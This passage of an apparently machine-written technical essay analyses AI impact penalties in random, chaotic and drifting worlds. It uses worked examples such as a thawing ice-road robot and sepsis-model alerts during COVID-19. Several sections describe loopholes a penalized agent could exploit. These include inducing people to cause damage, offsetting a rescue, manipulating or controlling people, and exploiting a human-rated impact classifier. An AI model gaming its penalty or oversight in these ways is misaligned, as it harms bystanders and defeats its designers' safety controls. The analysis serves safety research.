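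## Random and chaotic worlds: when the agent's effects cannot be told apart from other change

The argument that outside change, such as wear on a floor, cancels out under an inaction baseline assumes that nothing happens by chance. If chance plays a part, doing nothing can lead to many different worlds, and whether outside change cancels out depends on which one the agent uses for comparison.

### A water level that moves at random

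Suppose the water level in a tank rises or falls by 1 centimetre at each step, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The penalty is β times the gap between the actual level and the level in the baseline world.

If both worlds share the same chance events, the two levels rise and fall together. The gap is always 0, and an idle agent incurs no penalty. But if a program simulates the baseline with its own coin tosses, the two levels drift apart. After t steps the gap is the sum of 2t independent moves of 1 centimetre, and its expected size is roughly

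√(4t/π)

After 100 steps this comes to about 11.3 centimetres, although the agent has done nothing.

If the agent has a valve that can hold the level where it started and closes it at once, only the baseline level moves, and the expected gap is roughly √(2t/π), or about 8.0 centimetres after 100 steps. Over all 100 steps, the expected total penalty is about 755β for the idle agent and about 536β for the agent that closes the valve. If closing the valve reduces task reward by 10 points, the agent does better by closing it once β exceeds about 0.05, so an inaction baseline can reward interference too.

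The agent can't do better than keep the level where it started unless it sees the simulated coin tosses. The starting level is the median of the levels the baseline might reach, and the median is the value with the smallest expected distance from an unknown draw.

Averaging over many simulated baselines doesn't help, because the rises and falls cancel and the average level is the starting level, the same as in a starting-state baseline. Comparing distributions, meaning all the levels each policy could lead to and their probabilities, works better. The table gives the expected gap after 100 steps, using the earth mover's distance to measure the gap between two distributions.

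| What the agent compares with | Agent does nothing | Agent holds the level still |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation, same chance events | 0 | 8.0 |
| One simulation, separate chance events | 11.3 | 8.0 |
| Average level over many simulations | 8.0 | 0 |
| Distribution over many simulations | 0 | 8.0 |

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, treat the baseline state as a random variable, and one measure they suggest is the expected largest difference between the features of the actual state and those of the baseline. If the two states are drawn independently, this measure penalizes even an idle agent for chance differences between them. AUP with single-step comparisons avoids this because it compares expected values, which, as Naiff and Goel point out, are not random even in a random world.

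Comparing distributions takes a lot of simulation. SafeLife's side-effect score uses 1,000 successive states per run, yet Wainwright and Eckersley found that two runs in which the agent did nothing still differed by roughly 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of states, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 states. Using one long run also assumes that the board passes through all its typical states within that run. This is reasonable for SafeLife, where patterns settle down or regrow quickly, but it fails for the tank, where the levels in two separate runs tend to move further apart the longer the runs last.

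### Where the no-interference theorem stops

Proposition 2, which rules out an interference incentive for the future-task reward with a baseline policy, covers only deterministic worlds. For worlds with chance, Krakovna and colleagues give this value for future task i:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = Σₙ Σₘ P(N(s) = n) · P(N(s′) = m) · γ to the power max(n, m)

As before, s and s′ are the states of the agent and the reference agent, and N is the number of steps to the goal. Multiplying the two probabilities treats chance outcomes for the two agents as independent. The algorithm also draws each world's next state separately. Neither choice makes a difference in a deterministic gridworld.

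In an example from the paper's appendix, it matters whether the agent's world and the do-nothing baseline world share the same luck. The agent stands idle in a room, and a person walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose that the only future task requires a whole vase, and that nobody can repair a broken one. The agent then gets credit only if the vase is whole in both worlds. If the agent does nothing and the two worlds have separate luck, the probability of credit is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it holds the person back, its own vase is certain to survive and the probability rises to 0.9. The agent therefore has an interference incentive, even though the penalty uses a do-nothing baseline. Shared luck removes this incentive, because if the agent does nothing, the vase breaks in both worlds or in neither, and the probability is already 0.9.

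Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in the 10% of cases and to leave the vase alone in the other 90%. They conclude that the comparison should be with one specific alternative, in which the person either was or wasn't going to knock over the vase. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, where the designer can run both worlds with the same random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Fixing the seed makes the world deterministic, so the deterministic argument applies again. Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun events to find out whether the person would have knocked over the vase anyway. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to make the comparison there, and they left the stochastic case to future work.

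Lindner and colleagues suggest almost the opposite, which is to compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's actions, averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein's 2015 penalty already had this form, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working impact penalty that used it.

This approach has a loophole. If the comparison records only whether the vase is broken, an agent could always keep the person out and then smash the vase with probability 0.1. The probability of a broken vase would stay at 0.1, so the penalty would be zero. The comparison would detect this if it also recorded whether the person entered the room, but the designer would have to think of including that. A real robot will probably have to use probabilities anyway, because it has no random seed to share between the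 two cases.

### When every action changes the weather

Giving the worlds being compared the same chance events doesn't help if they are chaotic, because tiny differences between them grow into large ones. Suppose a robot crossing a courtyard disturbs the air by a millionth of the normal variation in the weather, and the difference doubles every day. After 20 days, it is about as large as the normal variation. The weather in the world where the robot stayed still is then no closer to the actual weather than another year's weather would be.

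In the tank, the penalty for doing nothing came from a badly simulated baseline. Here the robot would incur a large penalty even with a perfect baseline, because its walk did, strictly speaking, change the weather. Lindner and colleagues note that both inaction baselines have this problem.

A small calculation shows why adjusting the penalty weight β doesn't solve it. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box by a careful route, or 10.5 points by a shortcut that breaks a vase. Either route changes the weather, which adds 100 to the deviation, and the broken vase adds 1 more. The robot will deliver the box by the careful route rather than stay still only if

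10 − 100β > 0, so β must be below 0.1.

It will prefer the careful route to the shortcut only if

10 − 100β > 10.5 − 101β, so β must be above 0.5.

No weight β satisfies both conditions. The robot does nothing if the weight is high, but if the weight is low enough to let it work, it breaks the vase because the penalty for doing so is too small to stop it.

Lindner and colleagues limit the problem to worlds that are sensitive to typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for a wide variety of tasks. If only an unusual action like firing a weapon has unpredictable consequences, a penalty that prevents it does little to reduce the agent's usefulness. They also observe that the incentive to do nothing grows as an agent gets better at predicting. A robot with a powerful physics engine might foresee that its walk will change the weather, but one with a crude model doesn't. Making the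 robot worse at prediction is a poor remedy because it needs to foresee harm to avoid it.

Random change should affect some deviation measures less than others. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that reachability measures become particularly difficult in random worlds because nearly every state the agent visits is unique. A measure based on auxiliary goals has an advantage because two different but ordinary weeks of weather leave most goals about equally attainable. AUP's results on SafeLife's boards with spawners are consistent with this. Lindner and colleagues argue that the deviation measure has to distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane, and that this requires some judgement about which changes are bad.

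### Ignoring the details

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized the problem of chaos in 2015. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob, partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they don't think it should count as high impact, because many trivial events could have swung such an election. They would instead measure impact by how much turning the AI on changes the probabilities of different outcomes, as estimated beforehand.

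If the AI can't tell which way apricots will move the voter, its model gives Alice the same chance of winning whether the AI is on or off, and the breakfast adds nothing to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein note that poor prediction thus helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. An AI that can predict the voter perfectly loses this protection, but it could also choose the breakfast to elect Alice, in which case a penalty seems right. The distinction works only if the AI uses the same model for planning and computing its penalty. If the planning model is more accurate, the AI can aim for effects that count as noise in the penalty.

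Their second step is to describe the world coarsely, which is the purpose of the variables in their penalty. In full physical detail, a world that contains the running AI has zero probability if the AI is off, so the two sets of possible worlds don't overlap. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore treat two worlds as the same if all the variables match, with continuous quantities rounded into bins. A slight difference in an atom's position then doesn't matter.

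The AI's own electricity consumption would be a poor choice of variable because it would reveal whether the AI was on, but a whole county's consumption could be suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The variables also have to be diverse enough that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. An AI that already controlled the world could set all of them to whatever values it liked, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

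One of two weaknesses Lindner and colleagues find in this remedy is that using coarse features doesn't make the world any less chaotic. Small disturbances can grow until they affect coarse features too, such as specific weather conditions. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables include air pressure in Dhaka, which is part of the weather. An AI able to forecast how its actions would affect that pressure would again incur a penalty for almost anything it did.

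The other weakness is that an advanced AI may benefit from changing how it represents the world, because a better representation gives better predictions. If it does, the designer no longer controls how fine the features are. Naiff and Goel see a similar risk whenever an agent refines its world model, since its idea of low impact may no longer match what people mean by the phrase. They suggest training a separate classifier on human ratings of impact, so that updates to the world model don't alter it. They also warn that an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

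The size of a change is a poor guide to which features to keep. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that has tipped the Earth very slightly off balance and can estimate how this will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. The features therefore have to reflect what people care about, but impact penalties were meant to avoid the need to specify that.

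### People who respond to the agent

People cause a further difficulty because they notice what an agent does and respond to it. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that news of an AI having done something could by itself influence AI research, economic policy and philosophy. An AI could predict much of this influence, so ignoring unpredictable effects wouldn't help. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that in some cases there may be no safe weight for the penalty, because the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

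In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner asks which of these reactions should count against the agent. In one of his examples, the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then decides to break it. The person could break the vase only because it had moved, so it would have stayed whole if the agent had done nothing, and the agent is penalized for the person's decision. This gives the agent a reason to stop other people from causing effects it would be penalized for, a behaviour Turner calls clinginess.

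His solution is to compare the machine's plan with inaction turn by turn, so that the machine is penalized for its own effects but not for the person's choices. This lets the machine avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. Turner doubts that anyone can close this loophole without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase differs morally from doing something innocent, after which someone decides to break a vase, but in both cases a person breaks the vase after the machine acts.

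A commenter on the post was less sure that penalizing an agent for people's reactions would lead it to control them. Controlling people is itself a large effect, so the agent might instead learn to avoid undue influence. The commenter thought the stepwise baseline probably prevents offsetting but leaves room for manipulation, while the inaction baseline probably prevents manipulation but leaves room for offsetting. For example, if an agent deflects an asteroid, everything people do afterwards differs from an inaction baseline in which they are dead, so the agent has a reason to undo the rescue. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can do severe harm even in ordinary cases, because people may have made decisions that rely on that change.

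An inaction baseline also needs a prediction of what people would do if the agent did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein expect they would probably try to switch the AI on again, and Turner expects them to conclude that the design had failed and try another design. The baseline world would then contain a second AI. If that AI were similar to the first, it too would be predicting what would happen if it did nothing and people replaced it, and Turner could not say where this regress would end. He thought comparing turn by turn avoided the problem.

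Even a simple office robot needs to predict what would have happened without it. Suppose the staff start using the stairs a month after the robot arrives. They may be avoiding the robot in the corridor, in which case it partly caused the change, or they may have taken up exercise. Both explanations fit what the robot observes. Records from before it arrived would help to distinguish them, but only if the staff's habits haven't since changed for unrelated reasons.

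## An ice road that grows more dangerous: drift beyond the uncertainty set

Suppose an agent could distinguish its own effects from all other changes, so that its penalty never included the effects of weather, chance or other people's habits. This would solve the problems of random and chaotic worlds, but a short proof shows that the world could still drift outside the uncertainty set.

### Splitting the world in two

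Write the state of the world as (x, y), where x is everything the agent can't affect and y is everything it can. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define this split through the transition law. In the notation used here, x is exogenous if

P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(y′ | x, y, a)

The action a appears only in the second factor, so the agent's actions don't change how x develops, but x can affect y. In one of their examples, an agent adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network. Customer demand depends on news and traffic accidents, not on the settings, but it strongly affects how many customers get a slow connection.

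Now let x include every outside factor that shapes the law for y, even if the agent's own description of the world leaves it out. Each value of x then gives a law P(y′ | x, y, a), and that law is either in the uncertainty set or not. Let G be the collection of values of x for which it is. For every policy π,

P(xₜ is in G | the agent follows π) = P(xₜ is in G)

because x moves according to P(x′ | x), which contains no action. A reward or penalty can only influence the world through the agent's policy. So if x alone decides whether the law stays in the set, no penalty can make this more likely, whatever its baseline, deviation measure or weight.

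A separate question is whether a penalty on drift changes what the agent does with y. The answer is simplest for an additive deviation measure, one that splits into a part for x and a part for y:

d(s; b) = d(x; b_x) + d(y; b_y)

Under both inaction baselines, x is the same in the actual world and the baseline world, so the first part is zero. If a program simulates the baseline with separate chance events, the first part isn't zero, but its expected value is the same for every policy. Under the starting-state baseline, the first part grows as the world moves away from x₀, at the same rate whatever the agent does.

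Dietterich and colleagues prove that a term of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged. Let U(x; h) be the expected total of the x part over the remaining h steps, and W(x, y; h) the best achievable total of everything else. Then

V(x, y; h) = U(x; h) + W(x, y; h)

The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the x part is the same for every action, so it comes out of the maximization. With h steps left, the expected value of U(x′; h − 1) also comes out, because the action does not affect x′. Only W remains inside the maximization, so a policy that maximizes W also maximizes V.

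The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't cover an agent that ends the episode early to avoid further penalties. Ending the episode early doesn't affect x either.

A charge that can't change the best policy can also make that policy harder to find, which is why Dietterich and colleagues wanted to remove such terms. They consider how many trial runs an agent needs to estimate the value of a policy. By their bound, removing the exogenous part reduces this number exactly when

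Var(exogenous total) > −2 · Cov(exogenous total, everything else)

Suppose a warm winter brings both a large penalty for melted ice and more accidents. The two totals tend to be low in the same winters, so the covariance is positive and the condition holds. A starting-state penalty on the melting then only adds noise to the agent's training.

The split doesn't mean that outside change never matters to a penalty, because x can change y. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of an agent that operates a dam. If l is the water level, q the net inflow and a the amount the agent releases,

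lₜ₊₁ = lₜ + qₜ − aₜ

The weather determines q, so q belongs to x, while the level belongs to y. Say 50 units of water flow in over five days and the agent releases 40. The level is then 10 units above where it started, but 40 units below where it would have been without any release. A starting-state penalty on the level gives the agent a reason to release exactly what flows in, and an inaction penalty gives it a reason to release nothing, but neither penalty affects how much rain falls.

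Even here the split is an approximation. Maran and colleagues point out that evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on the water level. They treat the inflow as exogenous for reservoirs with roughly vertical walls and little evaporation.

### If the measure is not additive

Reachability and attainable utility don't generally split into a part for x and a part for y. The result about G doesn't depend on additivity, so no penalty steers x here either. But drift in x can now change the size of the agent's penalty for its own effects on y.

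For example, a measure might work like straight-line distance, the square root of d_x² + d_y². With a starting-state baseline and no drift, an agent that changes y by 1 unit causes a deviation of 1. Once x has drifted by 10 units, the same action raises the deviation from 10 to about 10.05, an increase only a twentieth as large for the same damage.

In the extreme case, drift makes it impossible to return to the starting state. This would keep the penalty at its maximum, as the belt did in the Sushi world of Krakovna and colleagues, so the agent's own damage would not increase it.

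A measure could also err in the other direction by multiplying the agent's change by (1 + d_x). Ten units of drift would then make the penalty for the same action eleven times as large. The agent would become more timid as the world drifted, whether or not the drift was dangerous.

Under the inaction baselines, both worlds share the same x, so drift can't saturate the comparison in this way. The penalty's size can still depend on x, as it did for the robot on the worn floor.

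### A robot on a thawing lake

The following example is invented, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each week, a robot can haul a load across a frozen lake or wait on the shore. It gains 1 point if the load arrives, loses 8 points if the load goes through the ice, and gets 0 for waiting. If the probability of losing the load is p, a crossing is worth on average

(1 − p) − 8p = 1 − 9p

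In training, the robot learned that p is 0.05, and its uncertainty set includes values up to 0.10. In the worst case in the set, a crossing is worth +0.10, which is better than waiting, so the robot crosses.

But the ice gets 1 centimetre thinner every week, and each centimetre lost adds 0.01 to p. The robot has a gauge that measures the thickness and knows the ice is thinning. The part of its model that predicts crossings doesn't use this measurement, so the thaw is drift for that part.

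| Week | Probability of losing the load | Average value of crossing | Is the law in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +0.46 | yes |
| 3 | 0.08 | +0.28 | yes |
| 5 | 0.10 | +0.10 | yes, at the edge |
| 6 | 0.11 | +0.01 | no |
| 7 | 0.12 | −0.08 | no |
| 10 | 0.15 | −0.35 | no |

In the first five weeks the law changes every week, but the guarantee still holds because the set is rectangular and closed. Grand-Clément shows that it would hold even if an adversary picked each week's probability after seeing the robot's decision.

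In week 6 the law leaves the uncertainty set, and the value of crossing falls below the guaranteed +0.10. From week 7 on, crossing loses points on average, and the robot would do better to wait. But its calculation still gives +0.10, so it keeps crossing.

Grand-Clément's result also implies that a robot planning in this way gains nothing by learning from its history, since next week's law may differ from last week's. The history would show little sign of the drift anyway. Over ten weeks the robot should lose 1.05 loads on average, compared with 1 under the worst law in its set. Its expected total reward after nine weeks is 0.90, exactly nine times the guaranteed 0.10. The expected total first falls below the guarantee in week 10, four weeks after the law left the set.

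Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, ran a related experiment on Frozen Lake, a small test world where an agent must avoid hazards to reach a goal and its moves sometimes fail because it slips. They gave several planners an assumed slip probability of 0.3, then varied the true probability. These are the shares of runs that reached the goal.

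| Planner | True slip probability 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty set | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Total variation set | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Wasserstein set | 58% | 32% | 20% |

The planner with the Wasserstein set, which measures distance by transport cost, did far better than the ordinary one at every slip probability, but it still lost about two thirds of its success between the first column and the last. The experiment doesn't show that this happened because the true law left the planner's set. Dam and colleagues used a wide radius of 0.5, and raising the slip probability from 0.3 to 0.5 moves at most 0.2 of the probability from some outcomes to others, so the true law should have stayed inside the total variation set throughout. A worst-case guarantee is only a minimum, and results can get a lot worse before they reach it.

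Oddly, the Wasserstein planner reached the goal in 10% of runs when its uncertainty set was centred on the correct slip probability of 0.5, half as often as when the set was wrongly centred on 0.3. The true slip probability stayed the same throughout each test, so the tests don't measure drift during deployment.

### What the three baselines charge for the thaw

Suppose the ice robot now receives an impact penalty of 0.2 points for every centimetre by which the ice differs from the baseline. Assume for now that the robot can't affect the ice.

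With a starting-state baseline, the robot loses 0.2 points in week 1, 1.2 in week 6 and 2.0 in week 10. It loses the same number of points whether it crosses or waits, so crossing still looks better by 0.10. With either inaction baseline, the penalty is zero because the ice would be just as thin if the robot had done nothing. The robot crosses every week under all three baselines, as it did without a penalty.

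If the robot could end the season, the starting-state penalty would make it quit before its first crossing, because each further week would earn a guaranteed 0.10 points but add a penalty of at least 0.2. Quitting would keep it safe from the thin ice, but it would miss six weeks in which crossing was worthwhile.

Longer simulations don't fix the inaction baselines, because inaction rollouts use the same outdated model. Suppose the penalty also covered lost loads, and in week 10 the robot compared a rollout in which the load is already on the ice with one in which it never left the shore. The outdated model predicts a 5% chance of loss in the first rollout, but the true chance is 15%, so the penalty is a third of what it should be.

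### If the robot can restore the ice

The conclusion changes if the robot can counteract the thaw. Suppose it can flood the road before crossing, and the water freezes and restores the ice to its original thickness for that week. The robot loses 0.5 points for doing this. By the following week, the new layer is gone and the ice is as thin as if the robot had never flooded the road.

The starting-state penalty in week t is 0.2t if the robot leaves the ice alone and 0 if it floods the road. Flooding is therefore the better choice when

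0.2t > 0.5

which is true from week 3 on. The probability of losing a load goes back to 0.05 and stays there for as long as the robot keeps flooding. In weeks 1 and 2 it was 0.06 and 0.07, so the law never leaves the uncertainty set.

This is an exception to the claim that impact penalties don't limit drift. It is consistent with the general argument because thickness has moved from x to y. Once the agent can control the source of the drift, a starting-state penalty gives it a reason to control it.

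It even helps with the task from week 6 on, when flooding and crossing becomes the best option. A crossing on flooded ice is worth 0.55 − 0.5, or 0.05 points, which is less than the robot would have earned by crossing the thinner ice in weeks 3 to 5 (+0.28, +0.19 and +0.10).

| Robot | Expected task reward over ten weeks, after the cost of flooding |
|---|---|
| No penalty, outdated model | 0.55 |
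| Starting-state penalty, outdated model | 1.23 |
| No penalty, correct model | 1.65 |

The penalized robot does much better than the unpenalized one because it floods the road, but it does so only to avoid the penalty. Its model predicts the same risk on thick ice and thin ice, and therefore no benefit to the load from flooding. This makes the flooding interference in the same sense as in the example of the diner's sushi. The robot would flood the road even in weeks when it had nothing to deliver, and if people on the shore were waiting for open water to launch their boats, it would be working against them every week.

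The exception also depends on the size of the penalty. The robot floods the road by week 6, before the law leaves the set, only if it loses more than 0.5/6 (about 0.083) points per centimetre. At 0.08, it starts flooding in week 7, after one crossing outside the set. A designer can work out this threshold only by knowing how thickness affects risk, and could put that knowledge into the model instead.

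Finally, the penalty has to cover whatever determines the risk, which here happens to be the thickness of the ice. If the designer had penalized changes in the snow cover instead, the robot might have spent the winter shovelling snow back onto the road while the ice thinned underneath.

If the deviation measure counts all differences, the inaction baselines penalize flooding. Without the robot's work, the ice would be t centimetres thinner in week t, so flooding the road incurs a penalty of 0.2t, or 1.2 points in week 6. Even a robot with a correct model would then not flood the road, since flooding gains it only 0.04 points over crossing the thin ice. A penalty of 0.01 per centimetre would be enough to stop it. If the measure counts only losses, thicker ice is not penalized, but the robot with the outdated model still has no reason to flood the road.

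### A robot parked on the ice

So far the robot could always wait safely on the shore. A no-op can be dangerous from the start, as it is for a car on a winding road, but drift can also make a safe no-op dangerous.

Suppose the robot's parking place is on the ice. If it stays there in week t, it loses 0.16t points on average, because the ice may crack and damage it. It can instead spend the week on the shore, losing 0.1 points for the trip. Someone tows it back to the ice before the next week begins, so each week is a separate decision. This time the robot's model is correct.

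Without an impact penalty, the robot leaves in week 1, because 0.1 is less than 0.16. If we add a penalty of 0.3 points for being somewhere other than where it would be if it did nothing, the robot loses 0.4 points in total by leaving.

| Week | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving without the penalty | Cost of leaving with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
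| 3 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The robot with the penalty stays on the ice two weeks longer than it should. The penalty doesn't count damage from the cracking ice, because the same damage would occur if the robot did nothing. A starting-state baseline that penalized changes in position would also delay the robot, because the robot started on the ice.

An outdated model could make the delay permanent. Without the penalty, a robot that assumed staying would always lose it 0.16 points, as in week 1, would still leave straight away. With the penalty, it would compare 0.16 with 0.40 every week and never leave.

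### Does low impact at least reduce the drift?

One reply is that an agent causes some of the change in its surroundings itself, and an impact penalty can limit that part. This is true, and it is a good reason to use one. Let P₀ be the law from training, Pₜ the true law at time t, and Nₜ the law that would hold at time t if the agent had done nothing. Then

D(Pₜ, P₀) ≤ D(Pₜ, Nₜ) + D(Nₜ, P₀)

for any distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. Total variation and Wasserstein distance both do, though Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't. The first term on the right is the agent's contribution, and the second is what would have happened anyway. A penalty with an inaction baseline can shrink the first term.

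Suppose each fast crossing permanently thins the ice by another half centimetre, while a slow crossing does no harm. If the robot always drives fast, the ice is 5.5 centimetres thinner by week 4. The probability of losing a load is then 0.105, and the law is outside the set. A penalty that makes the robot drive slowly keeps the law from leaving the set until week 6. Those two extra weeks could be valuable, for instance if an engineer is due to inspect the road in week 5. On a lake that wasn't thawing, slow driving would keep the law in the set indefinitely.

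But reducing the agent's impact does not change the second term. The thaw can move the law out of the set even if the agent has no impact at all.

### What if the drift is part of the state?

Another reply is that drift is only a state variable missing from the model. If the designer adds the ice's thickness and its effect on risk to the robot's model, the drift becomes exogenous change, as with the polish on the office floor. A robot that can't flood the road then crosses for six weeks and waits from week 7 on. Its expected reward over ten weeks rises from 0.55 to 1.41.

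This works, but only because the model has improved. The thickness is now a visible part of x, and no policy affects x. The same is true if the robot has no gauge and has to infer the thickness from the loads it loses. It can respond to what it infers, but an impact penalty gives it no more influence over the ice.

*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) relies on this lack of influence. An agent whose actions don't affect future demand, for example, "cannot manipulate future randomness", and so it may not need to experiment in order to learn about it. Maran and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm that estimates P(x′ | x) by counting what it observes while always taking the action that currently looks best. They compare its regret, the reward an agent loses while it is still learning, with that of a standard method. If X and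 Y are the numbers of possible values of x and y, A is the number of actions, H the length of an episode and K the number of episodes, the leading terms of the two bounds are

standard method: H² · √(X · Y · A · K)

their algorithm: H² · √(X · K)

With 100 possible values of y and four actions, the second is 20 times smaller, ignoring logarithmic terms. So a robot could learn very efficiently how fast the ice is thinning, even while parked on the shore.

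However, Maran and colleagues assume that the agent knows P(y′ | x, y, a) in full from the start. On the ice road, this is the probability that a load goes through ice of a given thickness. The robot doesn't know that probability and couldn't learn it by reading the gauge, even for a whole winter.

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) assumes instead that the exogenous part of the state can evolve arbitrarily over time, and that the learner isn't told which part that is. But the exogenous part doesn't affect the reward, so an agent can safely ignore it once it has identified the rest of the state. Ice thickness does affect the reward, so the robot was wrong to ignore it.

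### Why not make the penalty strong enough to stop the robot?

The last reply is that a sufficiently strong penalty would make the robot wait, and a waiting robot loses no loads. Suppose the designer subtracts a further k points for each lost load. In the worst case within the set, a crossing is then worth

1 − (9 + k) · 0.10 = 0.10 − 0.1k

If k is below 1, the robot crosses every week, including the weeks when it loses points on average. If k is above 1, it never crosses and gives up the 1.41 points available in the first six weeks. The robot should cross until week 6 and then stop, but no value of k produces this behaviour, because week 10 looks the same as week 1 in the robot's model.

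A designer who cares much more about lost loads than about deliveries might accept this and choose a large k. That is reasonable as long as waiting is safe. In the example, waiting was worth 0 by assumption, but that would change if people on the far shore started running out of fuel. For the robot parked on the ice, waiting was the dangerous option, and a stronger penalty would have kept it there longer. The agent operating the dam could face the same problem in a wet year. A heavy penalty with an inaction baseline would lead it to keep the water in, and the reservoir would eventually overflow.

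## Methods that respond when the world changes

The robot on the thawing lake kept crossing because nothing in its planning responded to the thaw. A designer can add a response that can work whether or not the agent caused the change. Hospitals needed a similar response in 2020, when COVID-19 changed the patient population whose records they were running through prediction software.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

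Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

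| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Within six weeks, daily alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

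The increase has two explanations, one based on exogenous change and the other on drift. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which Wong and colleagues say could explain the higher share of patients with alerts. That would be exogenous change, since the mix of patients had changed but their symptoms still indicated the same conditions as before. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the Michigan alerts as spurious and says the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be drift, or the nearest thing to it for a program that only makes predictions. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so their figures can't show how much each explanation contributed.

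The model was also weak to begin with, which makes the case a little less dramatic than it looks. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) describes a test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Michigan therefore probably lost little by switching the alerts off, and its clinicians could still diagnose sepsis themselves.

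An impact penalty would not have registered the pandemic, because the model didn't cause it. Under an inaction baseline, the same patients would have arrived with the same fevers. At most, the penalty could have counted the extra alerts, since they took up nurses' time. But penalizing alerts discourages correct ones as well as false ones, and it gives the model no information about what a fever now indicates.

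Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up committees to monitor their models' accuracy, and that clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgement. A hospital can also run a new model at first without showing its output to staff. If the data change, the remedies include recalibrating the model, retraining it or temporarily switching it off.

Later publications discuss what hospitals should do more than how many do it. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports growing interest in evaluating models in live clinical use, but says their performance there remains understudied. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* (2026) draws a lesson about changing patient populations from the sepsis model. It also cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave unsafe treatment recommendations, as an example of what happens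 without continuous learning and audit.

The remedies in the hospital example have counterparts in planning. An agent can allow for drift in advance, update its estimates as it goes, or stop and call a person when its observations no longer match what it expected. The ice road example shows how much an agent gives up with each method.

### Allowing for drift in advance

A crossing is worth 1 − 9p points on average if the probability of losing the load is p. The robot's uncertainty set goes up to 0.10, but the true probability starts at 0.06 in week 1 and rises by 0.01 a week.

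Suppose the designer knows that the thaw can't add more than 0.01 a week and widens the set by that amount, called a drift budget, every week. In week 1 the upper limit is 0.11, so a crossing is worth at least 1 − 9 × 0.11, or +0.01, and the robot crosses. In week 2 the limit is 0.12, so a crossing could be worth as little as −0.08, and the robot stops.

The true law now stays in the set all winter, so the guarantee holds. But crossing would have been worthwhile on average until week 6, and by stopping in week 2 the robot forgoes

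0.37 + 0.28 + 0.19 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.95 points.

Over ten weeks it earns 0.46 points, less than the 0.55 earned by the robot that ignores the thaw. It is ahead only from week 11, when the other robot loses 0.44 points on average by crossing once more. It is so cautious because its set has to cover two errors: the original estimate may have been too low by as much as 0.05, and the thaw adds to that error.

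The budget is also hard to set. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* used more than 109,000 cases to examine models that predicted deaths at a German university hospital. According to the paper, nobody could have foreseen at the start of the pandemic how much the data would change, so any adjustment had to come afterwards. A budget based on ordinary winters would likewise fail after a week of warm rain.

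Much of the work on robust planning uses a fixed set of laws that the environment might follow, and doesn't limit how fast the environment can change within that set. Dam and colleagues, for example, name changing environments as one reason a simulator may be wrong, but they give their set a constant radius. Grand-Clément likewise lets the law change to any other in a fixed set between steps.

He also shows that it matters when the adversary chooses. Suppose there are two roads over the ice, and in any week one has a loss probability of 0.06 and the other 0.14, but the robot can't tell which is which. If the adversary chooses after seeing which road the robot takes, it always makes that road the bad one. A crossing is then worth −0.26, so the robot stays on shore. If the adversary has to choose first, the robot can pick a road by tossing a coin. Its average risk is then 0.10, and the crossing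 is worth +0.10. A thaw doesn't react to the robot's choice, so the first calculation is more pessimistic than necessary.

### Planning from a snapshot

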